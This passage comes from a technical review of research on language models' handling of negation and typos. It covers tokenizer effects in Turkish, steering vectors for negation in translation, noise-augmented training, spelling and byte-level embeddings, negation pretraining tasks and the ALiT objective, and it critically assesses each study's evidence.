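A model can score high without understanding what a negation implies. A program that only counts sequences of up to five words scored 63.2%. The multilingual models averaged 94.5% on the pairs this program got right and 87.7% on the others. Familiar word combinations evidently make a pair easier, although the models can do much more than count them.

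#### The Turkish suffix

Güven and colleagues also tested Goldfish, a family of small models, each trained on a single language. The table compares versions trained on about 100 megabytes and 1 gigabyte of text with the average of the multilingual models.

| Language | Usual negation of a verb | Goldfish, 100 MB | Goldfish, 1 GB | Multilingual models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Suffix | 62.7% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
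| Dutch | Separate word | 66.6% | 86.6% | 88.8% |
| Czech | Prefix | 74.5% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| English | Separate word | 86.3% | 92.9% | 98.5% |
| Persian | Prefix | 89.3% | 97.6% | 94.8% |

The smaller Goldfish model did worse in Turkish than in any other language. Güven and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer is the cause. Goldfish splits "duymadı" ("did not hear") into "duyma" and "dı", and "duymayı" ("hearing") into "duyma" and "yı". Both words start with the same token, so the model can recognise the negation only by combining that token with the ending. A second small model, from a set called ParalleLM, splits the words into "duy" and "madı", and "duy" and "mayı", so the negated verb has a token that the noun lacks. This model scored 75.5% in Turkish with less training text.

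On their account, prefixes cause less trouble because tokenizers split words most reliably at the start. The Persian and Czech scores fit this.

The explanation is plausible, but Güven and colleagues present it as a hypothesis, and some of their results fit it poorly. Goldfish did almost as badly in Dutch, where negation is usually a separate word, so something other than hidden negation can produce low scores. The Dutch pairs come from a specialist collection, however, which may make them harder. Turkish was also the last of seven languages that the ParalleLM models learned, even though their tokenizer keeps the two words apart. Perhaps fusing the suffix with the ending creates many different negative tokens that the model has to learn separately.

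The two small models also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tokenizer. A better experiment would train the same model twice on the same Turkish text and change only how the tokenizer splits these verbs. The problem seems to shrink with more training. Goldfish scored 93.2% when trained on ten times as much text, and the multilingual models did better in Turkish than in Czech.

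### A shared direction for negation

If models represent negation similarly across languages, they could apply what they learned from English "not" to Vietnamese "không". Nguyen and colleagues tested this during translation in six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They built 350 pairs of short sentences in each of four languages, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight".

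They used 150 English pairs to compute a direction. For each pair, they took the model's vector at the verb in the negated sentence and subtracted the vector at the same verb in the plain one. Then they averaged the differences:

d = average of (h_negated − h_plain)

In a made-up example with two-number vectors, if "finish" has the vector (3, 1) in the negated sentence and (1, 2) in the plain one, the difference is (2, −1). Averaging these differences over many verbs removes most of what is specific to "finish" and keeps what the negated sentences have in common.

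While the model translated a new sentence, they changed the vector h at every token of that sentence, in a single layer:

h′ = h + α · d

A positive α should insert a negation into the translation, and a negative α should remove one. The experiments used strengths of 2, 4 and 6. An output counted as a success if it had the intended negation or lack of it, was in the right language, was not repetitive nonsense, and otherwise kept its content.

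Depending on the model and source language, the English direction inserted a negation in 48–100% of translations and removed one in 77–99%. It worked best in Gemma 3-4B, Gemma 3-12B and Qwen3.5-9B, where it inserted a negation in at least 93% of translations from Vietnamese, French and Chinese and removed one in at least 88%. The lower insertion rates came from the other three models.

Random directions of the same length typically inserted no negations and removed at most 8%, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the results. The insertion results are more convincing than the removal results because a model is more likely to drop a negation by accident than to add one.

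The directions computed from different languages were similar, with cosine similarities between 0.48 and 0.82. In the two larger Gemma models, the average similarity was initially about 0.96, mostly because of a single extreme number in each vector. Removing that number lowered the averages to 0.64 and 0.67 but hardly affected the interventions, so the very high similarity had little to do with negation.

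#### How far the result extends

The English direction also worked on sentences in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. In the three models tested, it inserted a negation at least 85.6% of the time and removed one at least 88.0% of the time. It was less reliable in Llama 3.1-8B on longer, more natural sentences. When these sentences were Vietnamese, it inserted a negation in 58.4% of translations and removed one in 65.0%.

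A single component from a sparse autoencoder could have nearly the same effect as the whole direction. In Gemma 3-4B, one such component responds to "not", "không", "ne", "pas" and 不, and rarely to sentences without negation. Nguyen and colleagues used this component alone to insert or remove negations, and succeeded at least 91% of the time in all four main languages. This is good evidence that the model detects different negation words in a common way.

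However, all eight languages in these tests negate verbs with a separate word, or two in French. The direction sometimes changed negative affixes in the output, for example turning "We are unwilling to participate" into "We want to participate". But the Chinese source of that sentence contained the usual 不, so the example doesn't show that the model would detect negation marked within a Turkish or Czech verb.

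The intervention was also stronger than ordinary negation. At a strength (α) of 4, it adds four times the average difference between negated and plain sentences to every token of the source sentence. In layer 4 of Gemma 3-4B, it inserted negations into 9.2% of English sentences at a strength of 2, 96.9% at 4 and 67.3% at 6. The experiment shows that the direction can control negation, but not that the model normally relies on it to the same extent.

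### Translating a negation without answering correctly

Yoon and colleagues analysed four open models in detail on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", and Nguyen and colleagues included all four in their study. The next table shows the models' answer change rates on the four text datasets alongside their translation results.

| Model | English negations kept in translation | Negations removed with the English direction | Answer change rate |
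|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 100 of 100 | 88% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 100 of 100 | 95% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 of 100 | 93% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 100 of 100 | 91% | 28.9% |

The first two columns come from short sentences translated into Vietnamese. On the more natural sentences, the six models still preserved whether the source was negated at least 97% of the time when translating from English and 93% when translating into English. These models can evidently detect "not" and reproduce it in their output, so their failures on negated questions probably arise at a later step.

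Translation depends much less on that later step. To translate "What is not the capital of Spain?" into Vietnamese, a model has to put "không" or a similar word in the right place, but it doesn't need to know which city the question excludes. To answer the question, it has to find "Madrid", reject it and choose another city.

The wrong output also has less support in translation. "Not" may shift the scores too little for another answer to overtake a strongly associated one such as "Madrid", as Zhou and colleagues found with similar prompts. A translation that leaves out "not" has no comparable advantage, since nothing else in "She is not at the store" strongly suggests that she is there. Translation training may also help, because a negation in one language usually corresponds to one in the other.

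This explanation fits both sets of results, but the comparison isn't controlled. The translated sentences were simple and mostly natural, while the questions were often odd. It is also uncertain whether models use the same representation of negation for both tasks. When Yoon and colleagues subtracted their average negation shift, Llama's answers hardly changed, but they intervened at the end of the question in layer 24, whereas the best layer for controlling translation in Llama was 10. The difference may therefore come from where they intervened rather than from the task.

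A better test would be to have the same model translate and answer the same negated questions. If it kept the "not" in its translation but still answered "Madrid", the failure could not be due to overlooking the word. Researchers could then add the direction from the translation experiment while the model answers. If this made the model reject "Madrid" more often, the two tasks would share at least part of their mechanism, and the signal would normally be too weak for question answering, the harder task.

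## Training and design changes that improve robustness

Some remedies leave the model's weights unchanged, such as asking it to clean up a noisy prompt or restricting attention in its later layers. Others change its training or design. Most of these address either typos or negation, so improving robustness to one could reduce robustness to the other.

### Training on noisy text

The most direct way to make a model ignore typos is to train it on text that contains them while keeping the labels of the clean text. This takes extra training but doesn't slow the finished model. Tao and colleagues tried it on sentence-embedding models and decoders.

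The embedding models used contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of paired sentences together and pushes those of other sentences apart. One copy of BERT-base trained on ordinary pairs, and another trained on a set in which half of those pairs were replaced with a clean sentence and a noisy version of it. At 10% character noise, the first copy kept 52% of its score and the second kept 59%, though the second did slightly worse on clean text.

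They also trained the upper layers of several decoders on noisy text. At 10% character noise, the average divergence between the predictions for clean and noisy text fell from 0.30 to 0.17. Training on text with missing words instead of typos also gave 0.17, though this average covered fewer models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra training itself. Training a copy for equally long on clean text would help test this.

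More stable predictions aren't necessarily more accurate. When Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the last four layers of already trained models on noisy text, the noise measure improved but task accuracy fell to almost zero. A gentler version preserved accuracy on clean text but raised it by only 5 to 8 points on noisy film reviews.

Adding noise during instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow prompts, worked better. The table shows accuracy after standard training and after training with noise, at several rates of random character noise.

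| Model and task | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, news topics | 67 → 68 | 68 → 65 | 67 → 69 | 62 → 67 | 46 → 59 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, film reviews | 90 → 87 | 85 → 83 | 79 → 77 | 71 → 68 | 57 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 76 → 72 | 78 → 73 | 76 → 73 | 76 → 71 | 61 → 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, film reviews | 91 → 91 | 88 → 89 | 83 → 88 | 71 → 77 | 55 → 74 |

Tao and colleagues report gains of up to 19% with performance on clean text preserved. The 19-percentage-point gain is in the last cell of the table, where the noise replaces 30% of the characters and leaves only about 17% of five-letter words intact. At the 5% rate, which is closer to ordinary typing, noise training lowered accuracy in three of the four rows. It also lowered accuracy on clean text by 3 to 4 points in two of them. The method clearly helps with very noisy text, such as badly scanned documents,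 but these results are weak evidence that it helps with occasional typos.

### Adding spelling to the embeddings

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* adds the letters of each token to the input, so the model doesn't have to learn them indirectly. The embedding of a token t becomes the average of its usual learned vector and a vector built from its spelling:

e(t) = ½ [e_token(t) + (1/α) Σ Rᵢbᵢ]

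Here bᵢ is a learned vector for the byte in position i, Rᵢ is a rotation that depends on the position, and α keeps the two halves similar in size. The sum covers the first 16 bytes of the token.

The change adds few parameters because the model needs only 256 byte vectors, which make up about 393,000 of the 918 million parameters in the largest model tested. Across models with about 40 to 800 million parameters, it improved the loss on clean text by about as much as 8% more computation would. The largest model's accuracy at counting the letters in a word rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, but it still couldn't spell any word backwards.

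Most of the improvement in loss came from the letters rather than their order. Removing the rotation gives "not" and "ton" the same spelling vector, but it raised the loss only from 2.897 to 2.899, compared with 2.912 for the standard model. All these tests used correctly spelled text, so they don't show whether the model handles typos better.

Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, replaces the embedding table altogether. For each token, the method:

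1. makes a grid with a row for each of the 256 possible bytes and a column for each position;
2. puts a 1 wherever the token has that byte in that position, so "not" gets a 1 for "n" in column 1, "o" in column 2 and "t" in column 3;
3. scales the grid by the length of the token;
4. multiplies it by one learned matrix to get a vector of the usual size.

Only the matrix needs training, which removes 91–94% of the trainable parameters on the input side of a large model.

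Shravan trained small GPT-2 models with and without this change, three of each. The change lowered the average loss on clean text from 3.378 to 3.295. Shravan then compared predictions for 110 prompts with and without a typo. The top prediction stayed the same for 61 prompts with the new embeddings and 52 with the standard ones, though chance could explain part of this difference. The standard models also used the same table for input and output, while the new ones had a separate output table and about 3 million more trainable parameters in total. Each training step took 1.2% longer with the new embeddings.

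The drawback is that words with similar spellings, such as Shravan's example of "nation" and "notion", start out with similar vectors whatever they mean. This also affects negation, because the encoding puts "not" closer to "now" than to its own misspelling "nto". "Not" and "now" share two of their three marks in the grid, so their cosine similarity before the learned matrix is 2/3. "Not" and "nto" share only one, so their similarity would be 1/3 even if "nto" had its own token.

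The learned matrix can't correct this for individual words. "Now" differs from "not" in the same way as "how" differs from "hot", with a "w" instead of a "t" in column 3, so the matrix must give both pairs the same difference. Later layers have to learn that switching between "now" and "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. Spelling bee embeddings avoid the problem by keeping a separate learned vector for every token.

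Neither design changes the tokenizer, so a typo can still split a word into different tokens. The new embeddings can also preserve a typo. When the prompt contained "netwrok", Shravan's model kept repeating the misspelling through a 30-token continuation.

### Reading bytes

A model that reads bytes avoids re-segmentation, but its inputs are much longer. In Shravan's example, a 200-token English passage becomes about 1,000 bytes. The feed-forward layers then process five times as many positions, and full attention scores 25 times as many pairs. Newer designs, such as the Byte Latent Transformer, reduce this computation by grouping bytes into patches inside the model.

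ByT5 is the best-known early byte-level model, and its developers found that it handled noise and unusual spellings better than subword models. Later controlled comparisons had more mixed results. For example, Altıntaş and colleagues trained a byte-level model that coped well with some kinds of misspelling but not others.

At 10% character noise, the character-level encoder that Tao and colleagues trained led the subword encoders by at least 15 points, while training on noisy pairs improved BERT-base by 7 points. The encoders also differed in their original training, which may account for part of the lead.

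Reading bytes doesn't help a model tell typos from negations, since either can be a change of one byte.

### Predicting whether the next sentence is negated

To improve how models handle negation, Rezaei and Blanco created two training tasks from Wikipedia text, without human labels. In one, next sentence polarity prediction, the model reads a sentence and predicts whether the next one, which it doesn't see, contains a negation. If "The weather report showed sunny skies" comes before "But it didn't stay that way", the right answer is yes.

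In the other task, the model sees two sentences and judges whether the second really follows the first. The wrong pairs come from adding or removing a negation. For example, "The computer screen stayed blank" can be followed by "It didn't display any images", but not by "It displayed some images".

Rezaei and Blanco trained BERT and RoBERTa on up to a million pairs, using only "not", "n't" and "never", and then fine-tuned them on CondaQA. The table shows the models' accuracy.

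| Model | No extra training | Polarity prediction | Reversed sentences | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48.5% | 51.8% | 51.9% | 50.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 64.9% | 67.3% | 68.0% | 68.3% |

Reversed sentences worked slightly better than polarity prediction in every model, probably because only the reversed-sentence task gives the model the same sentence with and without its negation. Polarity prediction can teach a model when writers tend to deny something, but it doesn't directly teach how "not" changes a sentence.

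Training on both tasks at once reduced RoBERTa-large's accuracy on plain facts from Wikidata from 15.48% to 3.68%. The rate at which it gave the original answer to negated facts also fell, from 14.32% to 0.78%, but this could be because the model had forgotten the answers. Training on reversed sentences alone lowered the rate to 0.38%, and accuracy on plain facts barely changed, at 15.46%, so forgetting doesn't explain that improvement.

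#### More kinds of negation

Tan and Blanco extended polarity prediction to 214 cues. Their dataset, NegCue, has over 1.8 million examples, divided equally among affixal cues, single words and multi-word cues such as "no longer". They trained models on each type separately and on all three together. As a control, they trained other copies on sentences without negation, using the older task of telling a real next sentence from a random one. The table shows accuracy on CondaQA.

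| Extra training | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 54.1% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Affixal cues | 50.1% | 68.0% | 50.1% | 59.6% |
| Single-word cues | 48.3% | 65.2% | 48.8% | 59.1% |
| Multi-word cues | 48.9% | 65.4% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| All cues | 48.6% | 65.3% | 48.8% | 59.3% |
| Control without negation | 46.0% | 63.9% | 32.3% | 51.8% |

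RoBERTa-large appears to gain 13.9 points from affixal cues, but it also gained 9.8 points from the control, which was extra training without the negation task. Tan and Blanco state that this control training makes models worse, but it did so only for the other three models. RoBERTa-large's starting score is also doubtful, because Rezaei and Blanco got 64.9% from the same model without extra training. From that baseline, the gain from affixal cues would be only 3.1 points.

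The other models gained little. BERT-large's best score, 50.1%, is only 2.3 points above the score for always answering "No". Its group consistency rose from 2.2% to 6.7%. Llama 3.2-3B gained little on CondaQA but rose from 53.4% to 64.4% on ScoNe-NLI, a set of inference pairs that test the scope of negation.

Training on affixal cues, such as "un-", gave the best CondaQA results in all four models, and not only because these cues are more varied. When Tan and Blanco used six cues of each type and equal numbers of examples, affixal cues still came first, though by only 0.3 points in RoBERTa-large. They suggest that models already handle single-word negation fairly well and so gain more from training on the other types. However, the model's input is only the sentence before the cue, so the task doesn't directly train it on how "un-" changes a word. Perhaps the sentences before affixal negations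 are more useful for training.

Like noise training, polarity prediction adds no computation when the model answers questions. Another method adds a positive rewording to the input, such as "Extinct volcanoes erupted a long time ago" after a sentence saying that they haven't erupted recently. This brought RoBERTa-large to 67.1% on CondaQA, but it makes every input longer.

### Larger corrections for confident answers

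Yoon and colleagues designed Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT) to address models' tendency to repeat an answer after "not" is added, especially an answer they were confident in. This training objective exaggerates the change that "not" already causes in a model's predictions, and does so more when the original answer had a larger lead over the alternatives.

Let z(x) be the logits for the first token of the answer to the plain question, and z(x₋) those for the negated question. ALiT constructs target logits

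z* = z(x) + β[z(x₋) − z(x)], with β ≥ 1

If β is 1, the target is the model's existing response to the negated question. Larger values move the target further in the direction that negation already shifts the response. Let m be the gap between the two highest logits for the plain question. ALiT chooses the smallest β for which another token leads the original top token by αm. Yoon and colleagues set α to 1, so the new answer must lead by as much as the old one did. They capped β at 20.

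For example, take these invented logits for "Madrid" and "Paris", and suppose that they are the top two:

| Original answer | Plain question | Negated question | m | β | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less confident | 14 and 12 | 12 and 14 | 2 | 1 | 12 and 14 |
| More confident | 14 and 8 | 12 and 10 | 6 | 3 | 8 and 14 |

In both rows, "not" lowers "Madrid" by 2 and raises "Paris" by 2. This change is enough in the upper row, but in the lower row ALiT triples it.

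Softmax turns the target logits into probabilities p*, and training minimises

L = KL(p(· | x₋) ‖ p*) + λL_plain

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the model's probabilities match the target. L_plain penalises changes in the model's answers to plain questions, and λ, set to 4, is the weight on this penalty.

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B on 14,951 question pairs from one dataset. They compared ALiT with three standard methods, all with the same penalty for changing plain answers:

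- *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches the model to give a particular alternative, taken from another question of the same type.
- *Unlikelihood training* lowers the probability of the original answer without specifying an alternative.
- *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) teaches the model to prefer the alternative to the original answer.

The table shows results on the five datasets not used for training. "Right type" is the share of changed answers that belong to the right category, such as cities. Diversity is 1 minus the share of the most common answer, averaged over categories. The last column averages four general benchmarks.

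| Method | Answer changed | Right type | Diversity | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 78.0% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% | 77.4% |

A high answer change rate can be misleading because the new answers may be of the wrong type. DPO changed almost every answer but gave a new answer of the right type only 52% of the time, compared with 83% for ALiT and 86% for supervised fine-tuning. These percentages come from multiplying the first two columns.

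Supervised fine-tuning achieved this by relying on a few favoured answers. When the model's favoured answer was also the one to exclude, fine-tuning lowered the answer change rate from 34.2% to 18.8%, whereas ALiT raised it to 40.2%. In the other cases, fine-tuning raised the rate from 53.2% to 94.8%, and ALiT raised it only to 67.1%. These figures must come from a different sample or weighting than the table, since no average of 40.2% and 67.1% can reach the table's 85%. They still suggest that ALiT reduces the bias towards favoured answers without removing it.

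ALiT's side effects were small. Accuracy on plain questions hardly changed, and general ability fell by 0.4 points. Yoon and colleagues say this drop is smaller than with standard methods, which is true of supervised fine-tuning and DPO but not of unlikelihood training.

Another risk is that the model learns to change its answer whenever it sees "not". The benchmark can't detect this because all its negated questions call for a different answer. It would need questions with an irrelevant negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain, if not Barcelona?", where "Madrid" is still right.

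### Can learning to ignore typos teach a model to ignore "not"?

Noise training gives every edited version of a text the same label as the clean text. Suppose a training example pairs "The drug is now approved" with the question "Is the drug approved?" and the answer "yes". If the noise changes "now" to "not", the model trains on "The drug is not approved" with the answer still "yes".

A calculation, not taken from these papers, shows when this matters. If the noise replaces each letter with a probability of 10%, choosing equally among the other 25, "now" becomes "not" with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1/25, or about 0.3%. A real "not" survives with a probability of 0.9³, or about 73%, and keeps its correct label, "no".

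Suppose the training data has r sentences with "now" for every otherwise identical sentence with "not", and ignore other words that could become "not". After the noise, the share of "not" sentences with the label "yes" is

rq / (1 + rq), where q = ε / [25(1 − ε)]

| "Now" sentences per "not" sentence | "Not" sentences labelled "yes" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 82% |

The wrong labels have little effect if the data contains many real negations. If real negations are very rare, however, a model that fits the data perfectly will answer "yes" to "The drug is not approved". Treating "not" as a typo is reasonable in the noisy training data, where most instances of it are typos, but it fails on ordinary text. If users mistype one letter in 1,000, q is about 110 times smaller than at the 10% rate, so the model greatly overestimates the chance that "not" is a typo.

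The kind of noise also affects whether an edit produces a different real word. Noise that imitates neighbouring-key errors won't turn "now" into "not" in one step, because "w" and "t" aren't neighbours on an English keyboard, but deleting a letter can turn "atypical" into "typical". A filter that rejects edits producing real words would prevent both changes.

Adversarial training, which trains a model on the edits that damage its predictions most, needs such a filter even more. If a model handles negation well, changing "now" to "not" will greatly lower the probability it gives to "yes". A search for damaging edits is therefore likely to find that change, whereas random noise produces it about once in 300 tries.

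The experiments in this section don't show how large the conflict is in practice, because none tested both typos and negation. Tao and colleagues tested typos, while Rezaei and Blanco, Tan and Blanco, and Yoon and colleagues tested negation. Related evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues trained BERT to ignore synonyms and made it worse at noticing antonyms, but in HEROS, training SimCSE on labelled inference pairs improved both abilities. Inference pairs include contradictions, which noise training lacks, so the model also learns which differences matter.

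Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model on clean text, on noisy text with a real-word filter, and on noisy text without one, then measuring how well each copy handles typos and negation. If only the unfiltered noise made the model worse at negation, wrong labels would be the likely cause, and developers could fix the problem by filtering the edits or adding more negated examples. If the filtered noise did the same harm, the model would have learned to discount small edits in general, and cleaner labels wouldn't be enough to fix the problem.
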